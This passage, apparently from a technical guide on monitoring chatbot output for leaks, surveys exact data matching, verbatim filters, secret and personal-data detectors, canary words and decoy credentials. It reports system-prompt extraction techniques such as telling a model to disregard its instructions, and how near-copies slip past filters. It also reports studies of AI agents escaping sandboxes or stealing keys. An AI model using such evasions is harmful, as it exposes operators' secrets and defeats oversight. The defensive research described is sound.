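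A single field is often weak evidence, as the customer called Ward showed. For this reason, Trellix's *Exact data matching* recommends rules that require two or more fields from the same record, close together in the text. In Microsoft's system, the administrator picks one column as the primary field, which must have a recognisable format. The system searches the text for anything in that format, hashes what it finds and looks for the hash in the table. If the hash is there, the system searches the nearby text for other fields from the same row.

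In Microsoft's example, the primary field is a social security number and the row belongs to Isaiah Langer, born on 5 May 1960. After finding the number, the system looks for the first name, the last name and the date of birth, separately and in every combination. The more it finds, the higher the confidence it assigns to a match with that record. For fields of several words, such as addresses, it hashes runs of consecutive words and compares the hashes.

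A rule that requires supporting fields would miss a reply that contains only the number. Microsoft suggests running a general pattern alongside EDM, with the EDM rule raising an alert after a few matches and the general pattern only after many. That suits a spreadsheet full of numbers better than a chatbot that discloses a single one. A chatbot's operator could reasonably count any social security number in the table as a match, and require supporting fields only for names, dates and other common values.

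In a chatbot, unlike in email, EDM can also tell a customer's own record from someone else's, which a general pattern cannot do. A match identifies the row, and therefore the person, so a monitor that knows who is logged in can check whether the record belongs to that user.

Maintenance is the main drawback. Broadcom's *Symantec Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* calls EDM the most accurate form of detection but also the most complex to set up and maintain. If the operator refreshes the monitor's data only once a night, a customer who signs up in the morning has no protection until then, although the chatbot may be reading the live database. Formatting can also cause unnoticed failures. Broadcom's *EDM fails to match entry containing a colon (":")* describes an account number, 12345:6789, that never matched because the software treats a colon as a break between two values. The operator should therefore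 test the monitor with a few invented records in every format the database uses.

### Protecting the monitor's own list

A monitor's index gathers the organisation's secrets in one place, which makes it more valuable to a thief than almost any single reply. The simplest precaution is to leave out the values themselves. Microsoft's tool hashes the table before uploading it, and adds a salt, a random value that makes the same data produce different hashes in different organisations. Microsoft recommends hashing the table on a computer with no direct connection to the cloud service and uploading the hashes from another, so that the readable table is never on a machine that an intruder could reach from the internet. Symantec's *The Remote EDM Indexer* (2014) describes a tool that lets the department that owns the data build the index itself, so the DLP administrator doesn't have to handle the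 data.

Hashing protects a random key very well, because nobody can try 7 × 10³⁵ possibilities. It protects a social security number much less, because there are at most a billion, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes and compare the results with a stolen index. A salt stops a thief from computing the hashes in advance, but adds little other protection if the thief steals it too. Short values therefore need a keyed hash, with the key stored separately. Symantec's product, which Broadcom now owns, takes this approach, generating a new random key for each index and storing it in encrypted form, according to Broadcom's *Is it possible to move an EDM indexes between implementations*.

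The monitor needs the key to hash each reply, so an intruder who takes over the running monitor can still test guesses. Word sequences from a prompt should also be hashed with a key, since ordinary sentences are much easier to guess than random characters. Rolling hashes are designed for speed and offer no real secrecy. For a short prompt, the operator might reasonably skip hashing and guard the monitor as carefully as the application, which already has the prompt in readable form.

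### The 2022 test of a verbatim filter

*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study of exact matching in language models, and it concerned training text. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. The researchers wanted to know how much protection such a filter gives. They couldn't examine GitHub's, so they built a stricter one, MemFree, for GPT-Neo, a family of open models with public training data.

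Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a run of ten tokens that appears in the training data. If so, it sets the token's probability to zero and the model has to choose another. An output monitor cannot change token probabilities from outside the model, but the matching problem is the same. MemFree does this matching at a far larger scale than a system prompt would require, since the training data came to about 800 gigabytes.

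To make the lookups fast, Ippolito and colleagues used a Bloom filter, a compact way of recording which items belong to a set. It starts as a long row of zeros. To add an item, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and changes those positions to ones. To check an item, it looks at the same positions. A zero in any of them means that nobody ever added the item. If they are all ones, the item is probably in the set, but other items may have set those ones between them. A Bloom filter can therefore raise false alarms but never misses an item that it contains. For N items and a false-alarm rate p, it needs

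−N ln(p) / (ln 2)²

bits, which is about 9.6 bits per item at a rate of 1%, however long the items are.

The team stored only runs that occurred at least ten times in the training data, because models are most likely to memorise repeated text. This reduced the filter from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6. One processor core could make 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds. The filter cut the number of test passages that the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo reproduced word for word from more than 12,000 to four. All four occurred fewer than ten times in the training data, so they were not in the filter.

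A false-match rate of 1% applies to each lookup. A 50-token reply contains 41 runs of ten tokens, so about a third of harmless replies would trigger at least one false match. This was tolerable in MemFree because a false match only changed a word, but a monitor that blocks the whole reply needs a lower rate. Lower rates take little memory for small collections. One false match per billion lookups requires about 43 bits per item, or roughly 5 kilobytes for a 1,000-word prompt.

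Other matches were genuine but useless. Ippolito and colleagues ran the filter on the reference answers of standard benchmarks and found at least one match in 89% of the summaries of US congressional bills. The matching text included names of statutes, such as the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, that a correct summary might need. On a Russian benchmark, 43% of ten-token runs matched, compared with 1% to 5% on most English benchmarks. GPT-Neo's vocabulary came from English, so it splits words in other languages into more tokens, and ten tokens cover much less text. Measuring matches in words instead of tokens avoids most of this problem.

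Near-copies passed the filter easily. When MemFree blocked a token, the model often produced a misspelling, a synonym, different spacing or "&" for "and", and then went back to the memorised passage. The next nine runs all included the changed token, so none of them matched, and the model could copy nine more tokens before the filter could block another. Similarity to the original fell, but only to about 0.6 on BLEU, where 1 means identical wording. A human reader would call some of the output a copy.

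The filter's design was partly responsible, because it led the model to make small changes. But near-copies also got past Copilot's filter, which withheld the whole suggestion. Some appeared because the user had asked for a different style, such as variable names in another language, and others because the model made errors in capitalisation or spacing while reciting. Ippolito and colleagues concluded that blocking verbatim text is necessary but gives a "false sense of privacy" if it is the only protection.

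A monitor for a system prompt can catch altered copies better than MemFree did, because it can match shorter runs of tokens. If a copy changes every tenth token, no ten-token run survives, but half of the five-token runs do, enough for a containment score to flag the reply. MemFree could not use five-token runs, because almost any sentence shares one with 800 gigabytes of text. A single prompt has few enough runs for the operator to check the common ones by hand.

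GPT-Neo and the first Copilot are several generations old, and later tests have applied the same kind of filter to system prompts. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested a filter that blocks a reply if it contains the whole prompt or a long enough piece of it. They used five models, three collections of prompts and three types of extraction request, giving 45 combinations. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 29% and 99% of the time. The filter brought the rate below 5% in 40 of the combinations. The other five all came from one collection of short role descriptions, and the highest success rate among them was 32%, for Llama 3. Das and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply was close enough to the prompt in meaning, so a near-copy could get past the filter and still count as a success.

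Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, tested the strict rule that blocks any reply sharing five consecutive words with the prompt. They had another language model judge whether each reply gave away the prompt, including in paraphrase. Against 59 standard extraction requests and a set of realistic application prompts, the filter cut the average success rate from 59% to 3% for GPT-4.1 mini, but only from 42% to 18% for GPT-5 mini. It did much worse with both models when the requests asked for an answer in another language. Deep and colleagues recorded no leaks past their filter, but they counted only verbatim strings.

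## Recognising unknown credentials and personal data

When a model retrieves a password or phone number that is not on the operator's list, the monitor has to recognise it by its format and the words around it. This produces far more mistakes than searching for known values, and the error rate varies widely between types of data.

### Prefixes and checksums

Some credentials are easy to recognise because the issuer gave them a distinctive format. Access keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, start with one of a few four-letter codes, and the security firm Praetorian gives this regular expression for them:

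`(AKIA|AGPA|AIDA|AROA|AIPA|ANPA|ANVA|ASIA)[A-Z0-9]{16}`

It matches any of the listed codes followed by 16 capital letters or digits.

GitHub's access tokens used to be harder to find because they consisted of 40 hexadecimal characters (digits and the letters a to f), as do many harmless codes in software. In 2021, GitHub introduced tokens with prefixes such as "ghp_", and expected the prefix alone to reduce the false-positive rate of its scans to 0.5%. The new tokens also end in a six-character checksum calculated from the rest of the token. A scanner can repeat the calculation and discard any string with the wrong ending. Only one of about 57 billion possible endings is right, so a made-up token almost never passes.

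Payment cards have a much weaker check, the Luhn test. Starting from the second-to-last digit and moving left, the program doubles every second digit and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds up all the digits and accepts the number if the total is a multiple of 10. Whatever the first 15 digits of a 16-digit number are, exactly one final digit works, so one random number in ten passes. If a shop uses 16-digit order numbers, about a tenth of them will look like valid cards. The monitor therefore needs more evidence, such as opening digits that belong to a real card network or the word "card" nearby.

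A distinctive format does not always identify the issuer. According to Semgrep's *Secrets Story*, DeepSeek's keys and OpenAI's older ones both start with "sk-". A detection rule can also pass its own tests and still miss a valid key because of the characters next to it, as Mishra (2026) found in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*. A chatbot may put a key in quotation marks, in a block of code or at the end of a sentence, so operators should test each rule in all of these positions.

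### Entropy, surrounding words and checks with the issuer

Passwords and many older keys have neither a prefix nor a checksum. To find them, scanners look for strings that seem random, usually by calculating Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i, and the sum covers each distinct character. The result, in bits per character, is zero for a string that repeats one character and rises as the string uses more characters more evenly. The scanner flags any string that scores above a set threshold.

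Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, use the string "ThisIsAReallyLongString" to show how this goes wrong. Thirteen characters occur once in it and five occur twice, for a length of 23, so

H = 13 × (1/23) × log₂ 23 + 5 × (2/23) × log₂ (23/2) ≈ 4.09

A random 47-character string from the same study scores 4.12, so no threshold could usefully separate the two. (The study gives the scores the other way round.) The formula also ignores the order of the characters, so the first 16 letters of the alphabet, in order, score 4 bits, the maximum for a 16-character string.

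A scanner can avoid many false alarms, but not all, by requiring "password" or the name of a service to appear near the string. Basak and colleagues found that TruffleHog, a popular free scanner, could report "add-a-file-using-the-" as a GitLab access token. The string, part of a web address in GitLab's documentation, matched because it had the right length and the word "gitlab" was nearby.

The most direct evidence that a key is live comes from the company that issued it. The scanner sends the company a harmless request with the key, and the response shows whether the key still works. GitHub does this for some AWS, Microsoft, Google and Slack tokens. The check takes time and sends a possible secret out of the system, perhaps to the wrong company if two issuers use the same key prefix. Passwords for internal systems usually have no outside issuer to check them. It is safer to withhold the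 text first and then use the check to decide how urgent the alert is.

### Tests of secret scanners

Basak and colleagues tested nine scanners on SecretBench, a set of 818 public code repositories. Its makers extracted 97,479 candidate strings with 761 regular expressions, labelled them by hand and found 15,084 real secrets. *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) used issue reports, in which programmers describe bugs. These are closer to chat replies because they mix prose with code. *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) used 198 values from one organisation's live web applications.

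| Test data | Scanner | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SecretBench | GitHub | 75% | 36% |
| SecretBench | Gitleaks | 46% | 88% |
| SecretBench | Unnamed commercial tool | 25% | 48% |
| SecretBench | ggshield | 19% | 46% |
| SecretBench | TruffleHog | 6% | 52% |
| SecretBench | git-secrets | 5% | 21% |
| SecretBench | Repo-supervisor | 2% | 17% |
| SecretBench | SpectralOps | under 1% | 67% |
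| SecretBench | Whispers | under 1% | 38% |
| Issue reports | IssueGuard | 92% | 93% |
| Issue reports | TruffleHog | 55% | 94% |
| Issue reports | Gitleaks | 49% | 90% |
| Web applications | TruffleHog | 90% | 36% |
| Web applications | SecretSifter | 87% | 80% |
| Web applications | Titus | 78% | 20% |
| Web applications | JSluice | 41% | 31% |
| Web applications | SecretFinder | 4% | 32% |

Gorijala also tested four other scanners, and none found more than about 6% of the values. In the SecretBench recall figures, a secret counts as found if the tool reported it at least once in the repository.

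TruffleHog's precision ranged from 6% to 90% across tests that used different versions and settings of the tool. The tests also used different harmless text, which can affect precision. SecretFinder, for example, found 63 real secrets but raised 1,402 false alarms, because its patterns matched the hashes common in modern web code. Detection rates also vary by type of secret. On SecretBench, TruffleHog found 98% of the database and server addresses but only 17% of the passwords.

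The recall figures for the first two datasets are probably too high, since both contain only secrets that at least one of the 761 patterns could find. SecretSifter's lead also needs some discounting, because Gorijala wrote the tool already knowing what kinds of credentials that organisation had. After Gorijala added six rules to several rival scanners, the best of them did about as well as SecretSifter on unencrypted text. An operator may gain more from adding rules for the credentials its organisation uses than from switching scanners.

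### Sifting candidates with a language model

Newer systems use patterns to collect candidates and a language model to discard the false ones. IssueGuard passes each match and 200 characters of surrounding text to CodeBERT, a small model trained to tell secrets from placeholders and hashes. The patterns alone had 7% precision. Adding the model raised precision to 92% and kept 93% of the real secrets, and each prediction took about 10 milliseconds. On 178 real repositories, however, the model's precision for secrets fell to 51%, with 87% recall.

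*Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) reports even better results on code. Its combination of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and a separate classifier reached 97.5% recall and 99.8% precision, while the closest existing tool, CredSweeper, had 80.7% recall. IssueGuard's drop suggests these figures would be lower on unfamiliar code.

GitHub's *Clearer names for secret scanning detector types* (2026) describes using patterns to detect credentials that have a recognisable structure and a language model to detect passwords. An output monitor could divide the work in the same way. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes a second check, in which a language model examines how a program uses the suspected secret. For instance, a value that the program passes to a login request is more likely to be real. The check removed 76% of a set of customer-confirmed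 false alarms, but GitHub gives no recall figure, so it is unclear how many real secrets it also removed. GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* reports that, in its earlier password detector, a prompt that improved precision also lowered recall a little.

None of these scanner tests used replies from a language model, so the results may not carry over. In a repository, a password appears alongside file names, variable names and code that uses it. A chatbot asked for the staging server's password may reply with only the password, so GitHub's second check would have no program to examine. Models also write a lot of sample code with made-up keys. Operators should therefore measure precision and recall on labelled replies from their own application before relying on a scanner.

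### Detectors for personal data

Older detectors use both rules for fixed formats and named-entity recognition, in which a model labels the words that refer to people, places or organisations. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines the two. Several newer detectors are open-weight models, which operators can download and run themselves instead of sending customers' data to another company for checking.

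OpenAI released one such model, Privacy Filter, in April 2026. It reads the whole text and assigns each token to one of eight categories, such as names, phone numbers and secrets, or to none. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports 94% precision and 98% recall on a large synthetic dataset.

Outside tests give lower scores. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, compared detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect detector. On English customer-support text, Privacy Filter scored 0.60, Presidio 0.43, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o 0.42 and the open-weight GLiNER 0.35. On medical questions, GPT-4o scored 0.70, GLiNER 0.50, Privacy Filter 0.46 and Presidio 0.27.

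Privacy Filter's low medical score is partly due to the dataset, SPY, which labels only the questioner's own details as personal data, so correctly finding a relative's name counts as a false alarm. When de Bourcy and colleagues retrained Privacy Filter on a tenth of SPY's training examples, its token-level F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.96. In *GLiNER2-PII*, Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026) also used SPY and found that their own small model, which covers 42 types of data, beat Privacy Filter and three others.

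The differences between data types are even larger. The first two columns of the table show Privacy Filter's recall in tests by de Bourcy and colleagues, first for the value alone and then with a phrase such as "my home landline number" in front of it. The last column shows its F1 on customer-support text, which Uppala measured.

| Data type | Recall, value alone | Recall, clue first | F1, customer support |
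| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email address | 96% | 100% | 0.98 |
| Account number | 80% | 100% | 0.86 |
| Phone number | 32% | 92% | 0.92 |
| Name | 89% | 99% | 0.39 |
| Date | 22% | 89% | 0.53 |
| Postal address | 21% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Password or key | 36% | 71% | not tested |

Clues are particularly hard to use with chatbots, because the clue is often in the user's question. If someone asks for a colleague's phone number and the bot replies with only the number, a detector that reads only the reply has no clue to what the number is. The monitor can give the detector both the question and the reply, but act only on what the detector finds in the reply.

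An average score can hide a complete failure on one type of data. *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark with 51 data types in 25 languages, gives this as one reason for its design. In *PIIBench* (2026), Presidio did best of the detectors tested, with an F1 of only 0.14, but found none of the 23 card numbers. Its overall score is low partly because the benchmark includes many types that Presidio does not cover. Presidio may have missed the card numbers because it applies the Luhn test, which made-up numbers often fail.

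Results for other languages depend heavily on who tested them and how. de Bourcy and colleagues found recall between 94% and 97% in six western European languages. In 13 others, on newly generated text, it ranged from 80% for Hausa to 93% for Portuguese. Uppala tested only names, in general text, and measured an F1 of 0.40 for English, 0.27 for Hindi, 0.14 for Chinese, 0.04 for Farsi and 0.03 for Ukrainian. These scores are low partly because Privacy Filter looks for private individuals and general text probably names many public figures, but that does not explain why the Farsi score was a tenth of the English one on the same benchmark. de Bourcy and colleagues report 89% recall for Russian, but an operator with Ukrainian customers can't assume similar recall for Ukrainian.

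### Example keys, commit hashes and invented keys

AWS's documentation uses AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE as a sample key. It matches the pattern for real keys, and its entropy of 3.7 bits per character is above SecretSifter's default threshold of 3.5. A chatbot that explains how to set up AWS may print it many times a day. The simplest way to avoid these false alarms is to have the monitor ignore a list of published sample keys. Ignoring every string that contains "example" would be riskier, because people use such words in real passwords.

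A commit hash is harder to exclude because every one is different. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, commonly identifies each saved change by a hash of 40 hexadecimal characters, the same format as GitHub's old tokens. The hash's entropy is typically about 3.7 bits, so it too would exceed the 3.5 threshold. In SecretBench, the category that includes commit hashes has 66,690 candidates, and over 99% of them are harmless. The word "commit" nearby is useful evidence, but a coding assistant can check more reliably by looking up the hash in the user's open repository. If the hash is there, the monitor can let it through.

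Language models also invent keys, usually to fill a gap in sample code. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how this affects detection, using outputs from models in which they had planted fictitious secrets. A detector that checked only the format flagged 6,426 real leaks and 4,974 wrong values, a precision of 56%. The checksum in a GitHub token exposes nearly every invented token, and the issuers of some other keys can confirm whether a key works. When neither check is available, the monitor can replace the key with a placeholder. If the key was invented, this barely inconveniences the user, who would have to replace it with their own anyway.

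### A customer's own address

Suppose a customer asks the retailer's chatbot where her parcel is going, and it replies with her home address. A perfect address detector would flag the reply because it contains personal data, but nothing has leaked, since she is entitled to see it. The same reply sent to another customer would be a leak. No pattern or model that examines only the text can distinguish the two cases.

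The retailer's monitor needs almost the reverse of SPY's labels, because it should let the questioner's own details through and block other people's. As with exact data matching, it can do this by comparing each detected address with the records the recipient may see, provided the application identifies the recipient. Uppala's results suggest making the same comparison for names, which often produce both false alarms and misses.

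Harmless matches can also come from outside the customer's record. She may have typed a friend's address earlier in the conversation to send a gift, and the chatbot has to repeat it to confirm the order. The retailer's shops also have public addresses. The monitor can allow both kinds of address by keeping a list of the public ones and checking what the customer has typed. It should compare the whole address, because a customer who types a street name has not shown that she already knows the house number.

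An address that matches none of these sources might belong to another customer, or the model might have invented it. The monitor cannot always determine which, but the failed match is a much better reason to hold the reply than the presence of an address alone. If a daughter manages her father's account, the application should send the monitor a record of what she may see.

The monitor has to make the comparison separately for each destination, because the customer is allowed to see her address in the chat but the engineers who read the logs may have no right to it. The same applies to credentials, because an application that creates a new API key has to show it to its owner at least once.

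## Planting canary words and decoy credentials

Operators can also plant strings whose only purpose is to reveal a leak. In security tools, the term "canary token" can refer to either of two devices. A canary word is a random string that the operator places in protected text and the monitor looks for in outgoing text. A decoy credential is a fake key or password that triggers an alarm when somebody tries to use it. The service that receives the login attempt raises the alarm, so the decoy works even if nobody inspected the output that leaked it.

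### Planted records and honeytokens

Canary words and decoy credentials both descend from the honeypot, a computer with no legitimate use, so anyone who connects to it is probably an intruder. In February 2003, Augusto Paes de Barros proposed on a mailing list that defenders create accounts and documents with no legitimate use, which he called "honeytokens". The security researcher Lance Spitzner forwarded the proposal to a second list under the title *HoneyTokens* (2003). In April, Spitzner's *Honeytokens and detection* (2003) applied the idea to stolen databases. Some organisations had taken months to notice that intruders had copied their card or social security numbers. Spitzner suggested adding invented numbers to the database and setting the network's intrusion detectors to look for them.

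That July, Symantec (2003) published a longer paper that describes both of today's techniques. In one example, the defender plants the card number 4356974837584710 and searches network traffic for it, much as a monitor searches for a canary word. In another, a fake email to the chief financial officer contains a login for a finance server that is really a honeypot. Anyone who reads the officer's mail and tries the login sets off an alarm. If each executive gets a different login, the alarm also shows which mailbox was read. The practice is older than the term for it, and the paper mentions mapmakers who drew invented roads to catch competitors copying their maps.

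Planted data has to look real without belonging to anyone. Spitzner wanted card companies to publish card numbers that were safe to plant, so that defenders would not use a real customer's number by mistake. The number in the Symantec paper fails the Luhn test, so it should not be anyone's card, but a thief who runs the test can discard it.

The retailer could add invented customers to its order database. No real customer has a reason to see these records, so if one appears in a reply, the chatbot has opened a record it should not have. This detects bulk theft much better than targeted theft. If a thief copies a random 1% of the records, the chance of taking at least one of *k* planted ones is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is about 10% for 10 planted records, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. Somebody who asks the chatbot about one particular customer will almost never retrieve a planted record.

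### How a canary word works

Pienaar and Anver (2023), in *Rebuff*, introduced a free tool for detecting prompt injection. They define a canary word as a unique word or phrase in the prompt that should never appear in the output. *Vigil*, a similar tool, uses nearly the same procedure:

1. The application generates a random string of hexadecimal characters, by default 8 in Rebuff and 16 in Vigil.
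2. It puts the string in front of the system instructions, between special characters, and sends the prompt to the model.
3. It searches the reply for the string.
4. If the string is there, the application reports a leak and can withhold the reply. Rebuff can also store a numerical representation of the user's message, so that it recognises similar messages later.

Storing the message helps only if the alarm was genuine. After a false alarm, the tool may start blocking harmless messages that resemble the stored one.

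A 16-character hexadecimal canary is safer than an 8-character one. A coding assistant that prints a million 40-character commit hashes a day produces 33 million overlapping runs of eight hexadecimal characters. There are only about 4.3 billion possible 8-character canaries, so a monitor that searches for the bare string would raise a false alarm roughly every four months. With 16 characters, accidental matches practically never happen.

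Vigil generates a new canary for each session. If part of the prompt turns up on a public forum with its canary, the operator can trace the leak to a conversation, provided the application recorded which canary each conversation used. A fixed canary would also lose its value once it became public, because anyone could set off the alarm by asking the chatbot to repeat it.

Vigil can also use a canary to detect when an attacker has diverted the model from its task. In this mode, the prompt instructs the model to include the canary in every reply, so a reply without it suggests that the model has stopped following the operator's instructions.

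Detecting leaks with a canary works only if whoever extracts the protected text also extracts the canary. It fails if the model omits the canary, quotes only a paragraph that does not contain it, or paraphrases the instructions. Searching for the protected text itself avoids the first two problems. Gakh and Bahsi point out that searching for a canary takes less computation, since a prompt and a reply can each run to 3,000 characters or more. The difference hardly matters for a single system prompt.

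### The test of Vigil and Rebuff

Gakh and Bahsi tested both tools' canary checks in June 2025, using their document-chat application running on GPT-3.5. They wrote extraction prompts with five techniques: asking directly for the instructions, telling the model to disregard them, inserting long runs of repeated characters, making the reply start with agreement, and replacing letters with look-alikes. They built 11 classes of prompt, each using one or more of these techniques. In each class they kept 1,000 prompts that reliably made the model leak its system instructions, so an ideal canary check would have caught all 11,000 leaks. They also added 1,000 harmless prompts.

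Vigil's default check caught none of the leaks, and Rebuff's caught at most 1% in any class, because the model had printed its instructions without the canary. Gakh and Bahsi suppose that the model did not treat the canary as part of its "system instructions" or "initial prompt", so requests for those did not reveal it.

They then moved the canary into the middle of the instructions, between two sentences, but Vigil's check still caught nothing. After trying some prompts by hand, Gakh and Bahsi concluded that the model treated the special characters around Vigil's canary as code comment markers and ignored the text between them. Rebuff's characters did not seem to have this effect, but its check still caught very few leaks.

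An extra instruction at the end of Rebuff's prompt finally helped. It told the model that the canary was a secret, to be included only if someone asked for the system instructions. The check now caught 41% of the direct requests and 42% of those with look-alike letters. It did best on the seven classes that told the model to disregard its instructions, catching between 72% and 94%. This may be because those prompts mention the instructions twice, once to dismiss them and once to ask for them. The classes were all the same size, so averaging their rates gives an overall recall of about 72%.

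The extra instruction changes what the canary detects. In the original design, the model only has to copy the canary along with the surrounding text. In the modified version, the model has to recognise a request for its instructions and then follow a rule about the secret, during an attack that may include an instruction to ignore its rules. Gakh and Bahsi acknowledge that models are bad at keeping secrets on request. The extra instruction also identifies the canary to anyone who obtains the prompt.

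A model that has been told about a secret may also mention it when nobody is attacking. Gakh and Bahsi don't report a separate false-positive rate for the canary check, but their other figures suggest it was above zero. The complete Rebuff, with the modified check, flagged 3.4% of the 1,000 harmless prompts, while its other three scanners can account for at most 2.8%. If those figures are consistent, the canary check alone flagged at least six prompts. A random string can't match by chance that often, so the model probably output the canary unprompted.

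These results come from one old model and two tools that their developers seem to have abandoned. Gakh and Bahsi also ran the same 11,000 prompts against GPT-4o, where about 2% succeeded, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where about 19% did, but they did not repeat the canary test on either model. Eric's small test of Gemma 4 had the opposite result. The token was part of the policy text, with no instruction about how to treat it, and it appeared in every leak, though sometimes with added backslashes. So it seems to matter a great deal whether the model sees the canary as part of the text. An operator can check this by extracting the prompt from a test copy of the application a few hundred times and counting how often the canary appears with it. A canary made only of letters and digits avoids the backslash problem.

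### Decoy credentials around agents

To set up a decoy credential, the operator creates a key that looks valid but gives access to nothing, leaves it where a thief would look, and arranges an alert for any attempt to use it. Online services such as Canarytokens supply ready-made decoys. The alert does not depend on matching text, so a thief who encodes the key will still trigger it when they decode the key and try to use it.

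Once the retailer has moved the real key out of the chatbot's system prompt, it could put a decoy there, since nobody would have a legitimate use for a key in the prompt. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), which combines canaries with other signals, separates real and decoy credentials in this way. If the operator adds the decoy to the monitor's list of protected strings, the decoy also serves as a canary word.

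Decoys can reveal thefts that no output monitor could detect. In November 2026, KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reported an experiment by the security firm Dragos. Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI providers, each with its own fake secrets, and says attackers used secrets from prompts sent to three of the providers. Some of those prompts carried a setting that asks the provider not to retain data. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, removed the three providers. The thieves were getting the secrets from the prompts, so the model's replies could have contained none of them.

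Defenders also use decoys to catch AI agents, both attackers' and their own. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) combines decoys with hooks into the running model to detect and stop agents that exceed their task or escape from a sandbox (an isolated environment). Pogorelec's *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes* (2026) reports that the decoys would have interrupted 93% of the escapes in a replay of earlier tests. Those tests used deliberately weak setups, so the figure may not hold for a well-secured system.

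Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports 59 runs of the attack agent ARTEX in Amazon's cloud. Every run touched a decoy, most within five minutes. Tracebit sells decoys and may know better than most customers where to put them. In 2025, *Cloak, Honey, Trap* reported that its defenses protected all 11 practice machines tested from attacking agents. Those defenses combined decoys with traps and ways of hiding valuable files, so the result does not show how much the decoys contributed.

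*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) compared decoys with simply repairing the weakness. The target was a mock records service with a debug page that leaked a working key. In an exploratory run, Ghifiardi placed decoys elsewhere on the service and left the leak open. The attacking agent, a model with 9.7 billion parameters, had no reason to explore further once it had the real key. It ignored the decoys and exported the records in six requests.

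For the main experiment, Ghifiardi used a smaller model with 4 billion parameters, told it where the debug page was and changed what the page returned.

| What the debug page returned | Sessions in which the agent exported records | Sessions in which the service cut the agent off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| An error | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

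Closing the leak stopped the theft with or without a decoy. The decoy added an alarm, which let the service identify and block the attacking agent. The exploratory run also suggests that the decoy has to be on the attacker's route, in this case where the real key had been. This was a small laboratory study with weak models, and the agents had not been warned about decoys.

Stronger agents might learn to spot decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites work in which attack agents could skip machines they suspected of being honeypots. But *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Prinos and colleagues in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised. *PHANTOM* (2026) argues that existing tools produce static decoys that take no account of the organisation, and proposes generating ones that fit it. A decoy server password, for example, is easier to spot if it is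 in a format the company has never used.

Legitimate agents can trigger honeytokens by mistake, which weakens the argument that honeytokens produce few false alarms because no legitimate user has a reason to touch one. In another of Ghifiardi's experiments, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched the debug page, used the "leaked" key it found there instead and lost its access. Ghifiardi therefore treats the use of a decoy as strong but not conclusive evidence and recommends responses that the operator can reverse, such as a 15-minute block on that agent alone. Keeping decoys out of places that the operator's own agents normally search would also help.

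### What an alarm reveals and what it misses

In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) describes a group of honeypots he helps run, which hold files of fake Amazon cloud credentials. Over six days, six machines rented from Google's cloud stole 53 of the credentials. Within ten seconds of each theft, someone tried the stolen credentials on Amazon's AI service, choosing the cheapest model. Together, the honeypots' logs and the alerts showed defenders the time and network address of each theft, the files the thief asked for and what the thief wanted the keys for.

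The location in an alert may not identify the thief. A rented machine's address identifies the cloud company, and only that company knows who the customer was. The address may not even be the thief's, because in one case the attempt to use a key came from a machine that had never contacted the honeypots. The key itself is a more dependable clue. If the retailer puts one decoy in the system prompt and a different one in its staff handbook, the alert shows which text leaked. It doesn't necessarily show how, because the logs and the model provider may also hold copies of the prompt. A separate decoy for each session lets the operator narrow the search to one conversation.

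A decoy key exposes a leak only when someone tries to use it. It won't detect a customer who gets the chatbot to reveal its discount cap, or a rival who copies the whole prompt to build a similar product but has no interest in the retailer's servers. A careful thief may also take the key and never try it. Decoys work best against people who want credentials and test them at once, like the ones hrbrmstr caught, so an operator should not take the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing has leaked.

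### Auditing an application before release

Developers can also use canaries to measure how much an application leaks before it handles any real data. *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) audits systems whose prompts contain examples from a private dataset, such as patient records. In each round, there is a 50% chance that a canary record replaces one of the examples. The auditor sends a fixed question, sees only the system's output and guesses whether the canary was present. If the auditor is right in 50% of the rounds, the rate expected by chance, the audit has found no leakage, while 100% means complete leakage.

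An audit can expose a yes-or-no leak that an output monitor would miss, because the canary does not have to appear in the output. If the system gives one answer whenever the canary is present and another whenever it is absent, the auditor can tell every time whether the canary is there, although a search for the string would find nothing.

Choi and colleagues tried random hexadecimal strings, rare words and false statements, such as "the sun rises in the west". The hexadecimal strings gave the most consistent results. All three are deliberately easier to spot than an ordinary patient record, because the audit is meant to estimate the worst case.

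Some of the defences they audited promise differential privacy. This is a mathematical guarantee that changing one record can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The auditor's guesses give a lower limit for the real ε:

ε ≥ max{ ln(TPR / FPR), ln((1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR)) }

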